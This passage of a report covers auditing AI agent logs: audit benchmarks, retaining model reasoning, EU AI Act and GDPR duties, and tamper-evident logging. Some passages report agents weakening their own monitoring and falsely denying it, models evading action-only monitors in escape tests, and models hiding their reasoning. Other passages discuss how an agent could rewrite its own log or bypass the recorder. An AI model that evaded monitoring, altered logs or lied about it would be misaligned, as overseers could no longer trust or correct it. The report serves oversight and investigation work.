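- **Before a run**, the auditor saw only the agent's declared configuration and had to flag permissions that the task did not need. The test used 1,187 configurations and a score, F1, that penalises both misses and false alarms, with 1 as perfect. Flagging every permission scored 0.60, a rule-based scanner 0.65 and a language model about 0.70.
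- **During a run**, the auditor saw the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the trace and had to predict failure. On 376 programming runs, one method scored 0.74 from the first quarter and 0.80 from the whole trace, where 0.5 is chance. On 660 runs from a second benchmark, in which agents deal with simulated users, no method reached 0.70 at any stage.
- **After a run**, the auditor saw the whole trace of a failed run and had to name the decisive step, the mistake that caused the failure. In 126 runs, the best model in the main comparison was right 45% of the time. Two newer models, tested separately, reached 45% to 50%.

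The configuration test is relevant to step 5 in the shop's case, because an audit before the run might have flagged a credential with delete rights on both databases. The scores need caution, however, because in one of the six sources of configurations the needed permission always came first, so a rule based only on order scored perfectly.

CatchBench gives weaker support for fuller records than its design might suggest. Its three stages used different tasks and measures, so their scores are not comparable. Only the test during runs expanded the record while keeping everything else the same, and it gave the auditor more steps rather than more detail about each step. Run length may also explain much of the early success on programming runs. Failed runs tended to be shorter, and a model that used only the size of the run scored 0.79 from the first quarter. A live monitor would not have that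 advantage, because it cannot know when a quarter of the run is over.

Of these studies, TraceElephant gives the best reason to spend money on storage, and it supports storing the input to each model call.

### Whether to keep written reasoning

Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder keeps the action the model proposed but leaves the model's written reasoning out of the intent field. They argue that the reasoning varies in form between providers and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid logging it.

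The guidance from the Singapore meeting takes the opposite position. It treats auditability as the ability of authorised people to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions as well as its actions. It therefore recommends that developers log how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information affected its decisions, none of which appears in a tool call. If the shop's agent considered stopping at 40,000 rows and decided against it, only its written reasoning would show that.

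Some reasons for leaving a model's reasoning out of the log are stronger than others. Variation between models is a good reason not to build a standard field around the text, but an investigator reading a single run can cope with an unfamiliar format. Privacy is a serious concern, but it applies just as much to the prompts and tool results, which an investigator needs more. Contracts and product design may prevent many deployers from logging the reasoning. Some products show users only a summary of it, so the deployer has no full text to log.

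In TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues conclude that the main thing missing from earlier records was the input to each model call, whether or not those records contained reasoning. They did not test the effect of removing only the reasoning, so the paper does not show how much reasoning adds when the inputs are already recorded.

The text's value also depends on how much of the model's thinking it shows. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in May 2026, introduces a report based on 25 expert interviews about how auditing, monitoring and incident investigation could get harder. By December, the institute had reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The Mythos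 5 transcript had a similar gap, because the model rarely wrote down signs that its copies later recognised.

These findings make omissions from the written reasoning hard to interpret. If the shop's agent wrote nothing about the 40,000 rows, it may have missed the number, or it may have noticed it without mentioning it. A remark such as "more rows than expected, but the runbook says this is staging" would be much more informative. It would show that the model considered the number but dismissed it because of the runbook, or at least that the model gave that explanation before the deletion.

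The institute's December report also gives a reason not to rely on actions alone. When researchers told recent models to escape weakly secured test environments, the models got past a monitor more often when it saw only their actions. The institute believes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Its test covered monitoring during a run. An investigator who already knows about the harm has an easier task, but still lacks the same information if only actions were recorded.

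A deployer that can lawfully keep the reasoning should probably do so for serious actions. It should store the text apart from the main entry, with tighter access, and label it as the model's own account. It can also log how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) went into reasoning, using an attribute that OpenTelemetry provides. A high count beside an empty transcript would show that the model reasoned at length but the deployer did not receive or save the text.

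### Storage and personal data

The structured entries are small. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 272 bytes per action for a plain log and 476 for their schema, or 512 with the hashes and other data used to detect later changes. At that size, a million actions would take about half a gigabyte. Entries this small can't hold a long document or query result, so the saved content takes up most of the storage.

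The inputs grow quickly because the harness resends earlier conversation with each request. Suppose a run makes 30 model calls, close to the average for one of the systems in TraceElephant, and each call adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. Saving every request in full would store 930,000 tokens, or about 3.7 megabytes of text. Saving each new piece once, with a list of the pieces in each request, would store 60,000 tokens, or about 240 kilobytes. The shop could then rebuild any request exactly, as long as the list also recorded the order of the pieces and any summary that replaced older text.

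Personal data and credentials are a harder problem than disk space. The shop's query results could contain customers' names and addresses, and the transcript might include the credential that the agent found in step 5. A working credential in a log can lead to another incident, so the harness should record the credential's name and remove the secret. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain sensitive information and lets companies filter or shorten them. Shortening them can hinder an investigation, because the software may cut the line of a runbook that explains the error.

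Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the full content and store it separately from the basic entry, which contains hashes and details such as the time and the tool's name. Each action has its own key, so the shop could give an auditor the keys to three actions out of a thousand without exposing the rest. This protection depends on the shop's control of the higher-level keys, because software derives each action's key from a key for the whole batch. A court that obtained the batch key could read everything in the batch.

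This arrangement also complicates deletion. A company might try to erase a customer's data by destroying the action's key, which unlocks it, but anyone with the batch key could produce that key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the company must also destroy or replace the batch key. By the same reasoning, even that may not be enough while the master key survives, because the software derives the batch key from it. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that their method satisfies the EU's data protection law, and the times and tool names remain readable whichever keys are destroyed.

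### What to keep for each kind of action

If a company keeps everything, it will hold a lot of personal data, but basic entries alone may not be enough to find the cause of a serious failure. A reasonable compromise is to keep more as the possible harm increases, subject to any legal minimum.

| Severity | Examples | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Reading project files, searching documentation | The basic entry and hashes; the full content for a short period |
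| Medium | Changes that staff can easily undo, such as edits to a file with a saved history | The basic entry, the full inputs and results, and the earlier version |
| High | Deletions, payments, messages to outsiders, changes to permissions, first use of a credential | All of the above, plus the policy text, the approval screen, a snapshot of the affected data and any available reasoning |

The company has to set these levels before it knows which actions will cause harm, and it should base them on each action's actual target. The shop's agent described its command as a deletion of test orders on staging, where the data was disposable. A harness that relied on this description might have put the command in the middle category. The harness should instead identify the environment from the database host and treat an unknown environment as high severity.

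Sorting actions one at a time can also lose the cause of a serious action, because that cause often lies in a step that looked harmless. Reading the runbook in step 3 was a low-severity action, so the shop would normally discard the step's full content after a short period. When a run reaches a high-severity action, the harness should therefore move the content of all earlier steps in that run into longer storage. The request to delete in step 8 would trigger this move, and the shop would keep the runbook exactly as the agent read it, even if an employee corrected the address the next morning.

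## Legal duties to keep logs and report incidents

A company can mostly choose how long to keep its logs. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum period for systems it classes as high-risk, but those rules do not start until December 2027 and will not cover most ordinary business agents. California and, from January 2027, New York require incident reports only from developers of the most powerful models. If the shop is in the EU, its most pressing duty comes from data protection law, because its agent destroyed customers' personal data.

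### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The Act divides its main duties between the deployer and the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name. Here the deployer is the shop, and the provider would be the harness maker.

The provider must build logging into the system. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help people spot risks and substantial changes, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system in use.

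Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the deployer the same duty. Each must keep only the logs under its control, for at least six months or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. If the shop's agent were high-risk, the shop would have to keep the transcript stored on the engineer's computer for that long, so a 30-day default like Claude Code's would be too short. Neither article would cover the database host's own log, which is the best independent evidence of the deletion, because the agent did not generate it.

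Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the definition, which covers failures that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did. The latest dates run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

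- **2 days** for disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people across several member states.
- **10 days** for a death.
- **15 days** for other serious incidents.

The provider may send an incomplete report first, which is sensible because finding the cause can take much longer than two weeks. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the reporting duty.

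Reporting deadlines that start when a company learns of an incident do little to speed up its discovery if nobody has read the transcripts. OpenAI took at least 29 days to notify Services Australia after documenting the Medicare breach, nearly twice the 15-day limit in Article 73. A similar rule would have addressed that delay, but not the weeks before OpenAI found the incident.

After reporting, the provider must investigate. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but the rule does not require their permission. The harness maker could therefore study a copy of its approval screen without giving notice, but it would have to give notice before experimenting on the only surviving version. Because the rule applies to providers' investigations, it does not clearly cover an emergency repair, or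 a deployer that corrects its runbook the next morning and overwrites the text the agent read.

### Which dates apply after the 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 12, 19 and 26. These articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is, or is part of, certain regulated products under Annex I. Many published timelines still give the earlier start date for the high-risk rules, 2 August 2026.

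Article 73's start date is harder to establish because the article is in a different chapter, which the postponement does not mention. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, when most of the Act began to apply. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the two later dates in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

The bank's reading fits the amended Act better. Article 73 binds providers of high-risk systems, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. Article 111 also generally exempts high-risk systems from the Act's duties if they are already on the market when those rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Every system on sale today is in that position. However, no provision states this conclusion about Article 73 outright, and the Commission had still not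 published its final guidance on incident reports when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* covered the amendments.

Under Article 111, a recruitment agent first sold in November 2027 could stay outside the logging rules for years if its design did not change significantly. Companies often give agents new models and tools, so how long an agent stays exempt will depend largely on which changes count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

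### When a business agent falls outside the rules

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that an agent will usually count as an AI system and that the obligations that apply depend on its level of risk. An agent is high-risk if it falls under one of the uses in Annex III or the product rules in Annex I. Most other systems have no logging or incident-reporting duties under the Act. When the Commission proposed the law, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would remain unregulated.

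Whether a system counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on the purpose for which the provider supplies it, not on how much damage it could do. A coding agent that can erase a company's database is therefore normally outside the high-risk rules, while an agent sold to screen job applicants is normally inside them. *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that promotional material and contract terms can help establish this purpose, and that foreseeable misuse does not change it by itself. The draft guidelines also treat connected systems as one when each influences a decision, so a company could not avoid the rules by having one agent gather facts about applicants and another rank them.

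A provider can claim an exception for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, but it must document its assessment before release. Authorities can ask to see this document, and after a failure it could show which risks the provider had considered.

A deployer can also become the provider by using a general tool for a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A shop that ignored that restriction and used its coding agent to screen applicants would take on a provider's duties but have no right to this help.

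### What a lawful log can leave out

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. The logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no equivalent list for agents. A provider could argue that a log of tool calls and errors is enough, even if it lacks the runbook's text and the words on the approval screen.

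*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs do not satisfy the article when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This reading is reasonable because the rule is meant to make a system's operation traceable, but the article's wording does not settle the matter. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds a similar weakness in how deployers prove human oversight in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. It recommends that deployers record the reviewer's name and authority to decide, what should trigger an intervention, and where to escalate a problem. In the shop's case, the engineer's name beside an approval would not show whether anyone had told him when to stop a deletion.

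Technical standards could supply some of the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970, which reached the draft international standard stage in 2025, describes common capabilities and an information model for logging events in AI systems. A provider gains a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act only by following harmonised European standards that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, so following an ISO standard does not by itself prove compliance. Delays in preparing the harmonised standards were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

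The US standards agency, NIST, is working on how to identify agents and trace their authority. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre asked, in a concept paper, how organisations could log agents' actions verifiably and connect them to a person's authorisation. The paper proposed a project and created no legal duties. Surapani and colleagues found that few documented deployments could reliably trace each consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated, and let someone contest it afterwards.

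### Reports from developers of powerful models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including publishing a safety framework.

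The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include death or injury caused by tampering with a model or losing control of it, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

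New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses similar definitions and thresholds. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred.

Neither law would cover the shop's lost orders. The Medicare breach and the false tip in Philadelphia would probably not qualify either, because neither is known to have caused injury or damage on that scale. OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its monitoring and that one of them then falsely denied it, which is closer to what the provision on deception covers. But the developer would have to report this behaviour only if it materially increased a catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it did.

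The EU has a separate duty for general-purpose models that it considers to pose systemic risk. Since August 2025, their developers have had to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

The 2026 amendments also let the AI Office order a company to keep all data and documents needed to assess its compliance. This power covers AI systems built on a model from the same corporate group, with some exceptions, and certain systems on very large online platforms. An order could preserve evidence during an investigation, but not logs the company has already deleted.

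No federal law in the United States imposes comparable duties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals before Congress, none of which has passed. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the most relevant to incident access because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

### Data protection limits and duties

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies alongside the AI Act, and it forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. The six-month duty normally gives deployers of high-risk systems a reason to keep logs that contain personal data, but Article 26 makes an exception where data protection law provides otherwise. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging Under the EU AI Act* calls the six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules.

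The shop can't rely on that baseline, because its agent is not high-risk. It would need its own justification for keeping logs, such as investigating failures, and would have to weigh this against its customers' interests. Six months could also be too short. Anthropic's staff found evidence of a January incident in August, when a company that kept logs for only six months might already have deleted it. The shop could reasonably keep basic entries for a year or more and delete customer details much sooner, unless it needed those details because of a serious failure or expected litigation.

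The GDPR also creates a duty to report, because it treats the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach. The shop would have to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the loss, where feasible, unless the loss was unlikely to put customers at risk. A quick recovery from backups would help show that the risk was low. Whether or not it notified the authority, the shop would have to document what happened, the effects and its response.

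The table compares these duties with those that would apply if a high-risk agent failed in a similar way, for example by deleting 40,000 job applications after the rules take effect. The comparison assumes the incident is serious enough to report.

| Party | In the shop's case | Records to keep if the agent were high-risk | Whom to tell if the agent were high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Document the data breach, with no fixed retention period; notify the data protection authority within 72 hours unless risk is unlikely | Agent logs under its control, for at least six months | The harness maker immediately, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority; the GDPR duty remains |
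| Harness maker | No log or incident duty under the AI Act | Agent logs under its control, for at least six months; technical documentation, for ten years | The market surveillance authority, within 15 days; the AI Office instead if the model came from the same corporate group |
| Model developer | No duty to keep this run's logs; report to the AI Office only for a serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | The same, plus any records it agreed in writing to provide to the harness maker | The AI Office, on the same condition |
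| Database host | Tell the shop without undue delay if it learns of the data breach | No duty under Articles 19 or 26 to keep its database logs | The shop, under the GDPR |

The ten-year duty is the most likely to help the engineer, because the technical documentation it covers must include a basic description of the user interface. That description might establish whether the approval screen could show the database's name, but it would not necessarily preserve the exact screen he saw. In the shop's actual case, the AI Act does not require the harness maker to keep even the description.

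## Making later changes to logs detectable

A company that keeps a log for as long as the law requires can still change an entry before anyone else sees it. In the shop's case, the log of the approval is an ordinary file on the engineer's computer. If someone changed the recorded prompt from "Delete test orders" to "Delete orders on production", the engineer would look careless, and the file might show no sign of the edit. Cryptographic methods from the 1990s can make such an edit detectable but cannot prevent it.

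### Who might change a log

The operator (the company that runs the agent and stores its log) is the hardest party to guard against, because once a dispute begins it has a motive to alter the log in its favor and usually has the access to do so. In *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, a draft specification for independently held records, Emirdag (2026) objects that operators can alter the logs they control and that no third party vouches for those logs.

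An intruder who takes over the machine may want to remove traces of the break-in. An agent could also rewrite its own log if it can run commands from an account that can write to the file. The shop's agent may have that access because it works on the same computer as its harness. This possibility is worth taking seriously because the two OpenAI agents weakened their own monitoring.

Any of these parties could edit, delete or reorder entries. They could also keep two versions of the log and show each to a different person, which Bindschaedler and colleagues call equivocation, or a fork.

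### Linking each entry to the one before

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any content into a 32-byte value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different contents with the same value. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the whole entry before it:

`prev(n) = H(entry(n − 1))`

Suppose the shop's log has 1,024 entries, and each entry after the first contains the hash of the one before it. Entry 9 records the approved deletion. If someone edits the prompt in entry 9, that entry's hash no longer matches the value in entry 10. Correcting the value changes entry 10, so its hash no longer matches the value in entry 11, and so on to the end of the log.

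The software has to write the same data in exactly the same way every time. Otherwise, a harmless change in field order would produce a new hash and look like tampering.

The chain alone gives little protection against someone who controls the whole file. That person can edit entry 9 and recompute the links in the 1,015 entries after it. At the Flight Recorder prototype's speed of about 48 microseconds per entry, this would take about a twentieth of a second. The new chain would be consistent, so the forgery can be detected only if someone else holds a hash from the original.

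### Keys that change after every entry

*NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing the records of agent runs, traces linked hashes to Haber and Stornetta, who used them to timestamp documents. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, applied them to logs on a machine that an attacker might later take over. Their method adds a secret key that changes after every entry:

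`A(n + 1) = H(A(n))`

The machine uses key A(n) to compute an authentication code for the chain up to entry n. Nobody can produce a valid code without the key. The machine then hashes the key to get the next one and permanently erases the old one. An intruder who arrives after entry 1,024 finds only the key for entry 1,025. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so the intruder cannot recover the key for entry 9 or forge a code for an altered version of that entry. A trusted machine elsewhere holds the first key, so it can derive all the others and check every code.

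Bellare and Yee named this property "forward integrity" in a 1997 technical report. It protects the entries written before a break-in, and the trusted machine detects any changes when it next checks the log.

The method is less useful against a dishonest operator. It relies on the machine erasing its old keys, and an operator who controls the software from the start could modify it to keep copies. Schneier and Kelsey include among the threats a person who wants to "rewrite history" on their own machine, but the method works against that person only if they cannot reach the keys.

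They also point out that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting entries. Preventing deletion requires a medium that nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

### Proving one entry among 1,024

To check entry 9 against the hash of the last entry, an outsider would need all the entries in between, many of which could be confidential. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The software hashes every entry in a batch, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains:

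`parent = H(left ∥ right)`

The symbol ∥ means that the software joins the two values end to end. A batch of 1,024 entries takes ten rounds, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. To prove that entry 9 belongs to the batch, the shop supplies the entry and one hash for each round:

| Round | Entries that the supplied hash covers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 11–12 |
| 3 | 13–16 |
| 4 | 1–8 |
| 5 | 17–32 |
| 6 | 33–64 |
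| 7 | 65–128 |
| 8 | 129–256 |
| 9 | 257–512 |
| 10 | 513–1,024 |

The verifier hashes entry 9, combines the result with the hash of entry 10, and continues up the tree. If the final value matches the root, entry 9 is unchanged. The ten hashes take up 320 bytes, and doubling the size of the batch adds one more hash. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Crosby and Wallach in which a proof for a log of 80 million events takes up only 3 kilobytes.

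The Flight Recorder uses both a hash chain and Merkle trees, and it also links the root of each batch to the one before:

`R(t) = H(M(t) ∥ R(t − 1))`

M(t) is the Merkle root of batch t, and R(t) is the linked root. The first batch uses a block of zeros in place of an earlier root. If the operator removed a whole batch, the next linked root would not match what remained.

The last step, which Bindschaedler and colleagues call anchoring, is to store R(t) with an outside party. The outside party receives 32 bytes and a reference to the previous root, but none of the log's content. If someone then edited entry 9 and rebuilt every later hash, the new root would differ from the one the outside party holds.

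The operator can still change any entry it has not yet lodged. At one event per second, an entry could stay changeable for up to 100 seconds in a batch of 100, or about 17 minutes in a batch of 1,000. It could take a small business much longer to fill a batch: the shop's run had only ten steps, so 1,024 entries might take days. Its harness should therefore also close a batch at fixed intervals and immediately after any serious action. Someone outside the company should also watch for late roots, since an operator could delay them on purpose.

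### Whom each method requires you to trust

The outside party could be a commercial service, a public log or a blockchain. Some companies rely instead on storage that refuses changes.

| Method | What it does | Whom or what one must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones | Whoever controls the storage |
| Timestamping authority | Signs a hash together with the time | The authority and its signing key |
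| Transparency log | Adds a hash or signed statement to a log that others can check | The log's operator, though outsiders can catch some misconduct |
| Public blockchain | Stores the root on many independent computers | The continued operation of the network and the permanence of its history |

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage adequate for internal audits, but it is less convincing in a dispute with another company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that an append-only log under the operator's control can provide evidence of tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator.

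Transparency logs became common through Certificate Transparency, a system that publicly logs the certificates web browsers use to check a site's identity. Anyone can obtain a proof that a certificate is in the log, and a consistency proof that a newer version of the log still contains the older one unchanged. If a log operator showed two people incompatible versions, those people could discover this by comparing their copies. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to signed statements about products of any kind. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, published the design in June.

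Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a public blockchain lets the disputing parties avoid agreeing beforehand on whom to trust. This advantage is limited. The parties must still establish which blockchain account belongs to the operator, and the operator must still produce the entries, because the blockchain holds only the roots. A party could also decide after the event to trust a well-known timestamping authority.

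A blockchain makes the most sense for outsiders such as the Philadelphia police, who had no earlier dealings with the company whose agent contacted them. The shop already has contracts with the harness maker and the database host, so a timestamping authority would be simpler for it.

Schneier and Kelsey suggest another method that may suit these companies, in which separate machines record each other's latest hashes in their own logs. The shop's harness could send its latest hash to the database host with each command. The shop would then need the host's help to rewrite the log without detection.

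### What the Flight Recorder's tests measured

In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the full system took a median of 48 microseconds to record each event. A plain log took 20 microseconds, so the full system added about 27, although the researchers describe all 48 as added latency. The hashes and batch data accounted for only 36 of the 512 bytes stored per event.

About one event in a hundred took much longer, roughly 30 milliseconds, because it closed a batch and signed a transaction for the blockchain. A commercial system could do that work in the background. Even without that change, the delay would hardly matter next to a tool call that takes a second or more.

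The researchers estimated that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a "layer 2" network, which bundles transactions before settling them on the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computation used by 100 transactions on a test network, then applied assumed prices. Prices fluctuate, but the layer 2 cost could rise many times over and still be trivial for most companies.

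The researchers tested detection by tampering with a 10,000-event log at ten positions for each kind of attack. There were no false alarms.

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With anchored roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

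The hash chain did not detect changes to the final entry because no later entry contained its hash. The Merkle tree detected them because the system had already saved a hash of that entry when it closed the batch.

The perfect scores mainly confirm that the software works as designed. In the first three tests, the simulated attacker evidently left the old hashes in place. A dishonest operator would recompute them and present a new, consistent log. The fourth test comes closest to this, and in it the chain and the trees detected nothing without an anchored root. A company that advertises "tamper-evident" logs but anchors nothing outside its own systems therefore offers little protection against its own misconduct.

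The workloads were mostly synthetic. The researchers also replayed five real runs of a coding agent, with 38 events in total, and the protection again added only microseconds per event. They did not measure a timestamping authority or a transparency log, so their comparison with those methods is based only on argument.

### Drafts for a common log format

There is no agreed standard for tamper-evident agent logs. The most detailed proposal is *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an IETF draft whose second version appeared on 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. Anyone can submit an IETF draft, and the IETF's page for the first version listed it as an individual submission that the organisation had not endorsed.

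The draft requires a hash chain and makes signatures and outside timestamps optional. The new version also requires each entry to record whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. An entry written afterwards cannot prove that a permission check came first. But this record depends on the software reporting the timing correctly, so an outside timestamp obtained before the action would be better evidence. Sharif estimates that obtaining one takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, which is a short delay for an action as serious as a mass deletion.

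Two of the draft's privacy rules could hinder an investigator. The first bars raw inputs and outputs from the audit log, so the shop's entry for the deletion would contain a hash of the command instead of its text. The shop would have to store the text separately.

The second rule covers personal data that a company must erase. The company replaces the entry with a "tombstone", which keeps the original hash so that verification software can accept the broken link. An operator could misuse this to remove an embarrassing entry and cite data protection. The tombstone would still show that an entry had existed, and an investigator should ask for evidence of the erasure request.

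*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), also an individual draft, proposes a broader design that links the records of users, agents and outside services. In May, Kühlewind requested a meeting to form an IETF working group on the subject (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026), but the IETF declined the request on 6 July. For now, a company that wants a published standard can use the general transparency design of Birkholz and colleagues, but it would have to decide for itself what an agent's log should contain.

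### Integrity, completeness and truth

If the entries match a root that the operator deposited at the time, nobody has changed them since. A match establishes the log's integrity, but not its completeness (whether it contains every relevant event) or its truth (whether the entries were accurate when the software wrote them).

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system does not aim for completeness. It records only actions that pass through its recorder. If the shop's agent had started a separate script that deleted the orders, the log might contain the start of the script but not the deletion, and the chain would have no visible gap. An operator could also drop an event before it entered the chain. The linked roots make a missing batch detectable, but not an event the recorder never received.

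As a partial remedy, the recorder could run in protected hardware that produces signed evidence of which program is running, so an outsider could check that the operator was using the published version. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but the researchers have not built this setup, and they note that someone could still steal the hardware's signing key.

A hash chain does not check whether an entry was true when it was written. It would have preserved the false entry in which Joshi's harness recorded a running command as aborted, and it would do the same if the shop's harness copied the label "staging" from the outdated runbook.

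Log entries written after a break-in are unreliable because, as Schneier and Kelsey observe, a machine under an attacker's control will write whatever the attacker wants. An investigator therefore needs to find out when the break-in happened, preferably from evidence on another machine.

### Separate custody

Many of these weaknesses arise because one company writes, stores and explains the log. Schneier and Kelsey point out that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted computer can send each log entry there immediately. They were thinking partly of devices that often had no connection, such as smart cards. Most agents, however, already need a network connection to reach their model, so sending entries immediately should be practical.

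Under AGTP-LOG, an IETF draft, the platform that runs the log signs each entry, so an agent cannot forge its own history. But the shop could still sign false entries if it ran the platform.

Sharif recommends keeping two copies of the log, one that the operator uses for everyday searches and an append-only one controlled by a different party, such as a compliance team or an outside auditor. The two parties would compare their copies every hour or day. The choice of custodian matters because the shop's compliance team could catch an engineer who edited the log, but would be on the shop's side in a dispute with the harness maker.

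Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that the user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their own part of an interaction. They argue that an agent's own records are useful but not enough by themselves to give a third party evidence that the agent's side cannot deny.

This division also helps investigators find missing records. If the database host recorded a deletion that was missing from the shop's log, an investigator would know to look for an omission. Some omissions could still go unnoticed, because a custodian can protect only the records it receives, and both companies might miss the same event.

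### Showing an auditor only some entries

An outside custodian or auditor may have no right to see all the customer data in a log. The Flight Recorder's per-event keys limit what such a reader can see. The software derives them in two steps:

`K(t) = HKDF(master, t)`

`k(t, i) = HKDF(K(t), i)`

HKDF is a standard function for deriving one key from another. K(t) is the key for batch t, and k(t, i) is the key for event i in that batch. An auditor with the key to entry 9 would decrypt the content, check its hash against the one in the log, and use the Merkle proof to connect the entry to the lodged root. If the shop had supplied an edited version, the hashes would not match.

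A hash can reveal an encrypted entry if the entry is short and predictable, because someone can hash likely contents until one matches. Adding a random value to each entry before hashing would prevent this.

The shop could also disclose only what favours it. For example, it might disclose the engineer's approval but withhold the earlier count of 40,000 rows. If the auditor has the unencrypted part of the log, they can still see the number, time and tool name of each withheld entry and ask for the missing query. The shop could refuse, however, because it holds the keys.

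In Schneier and Kelsey's older design, a separate trusted machine gives out the keys and limits which kinds of entry each reader can see. This design suits a dispute better, as long as neither side controls the machine.

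## Preserving, obtaining and proving agent logs in litigation

A shop that holds the decryption keys to its log can refuse an auditor's request for a missing query, but it risks penalties if it defies a court order. In a US civil case, each side must keep relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit, hand over what the other side properly requests, and show that the evidence it relies on is genuine.

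No court is yet known to have ruled on whether an agent's log of tool calls is genuine. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026), published on 30 August, listed the first order directly testing such a log as a development to watch for. A court may have ruled since then, or a trial court's ruling may have gone unnoticed. The leading decisions on AI records concern chatbot conversations used as evidence about copyright or how a litigant had prepared. Nobody in those cases had to work out which step of a run caused a loss, so the decisions are a poor guide to proving what an agent did, though they are a fair guide to how judges treat large, sensitive stores of AI text.

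### When the duty to preserve begins

The duty to preserve evidence begins when a party knows, or reasonably should know, that litigation is likely. Subject to Inquiry, a blog by the law firm McGuireWoods, lists a claim letter or a demand as possible triggers. The duty applies to claimants as well as defendants.

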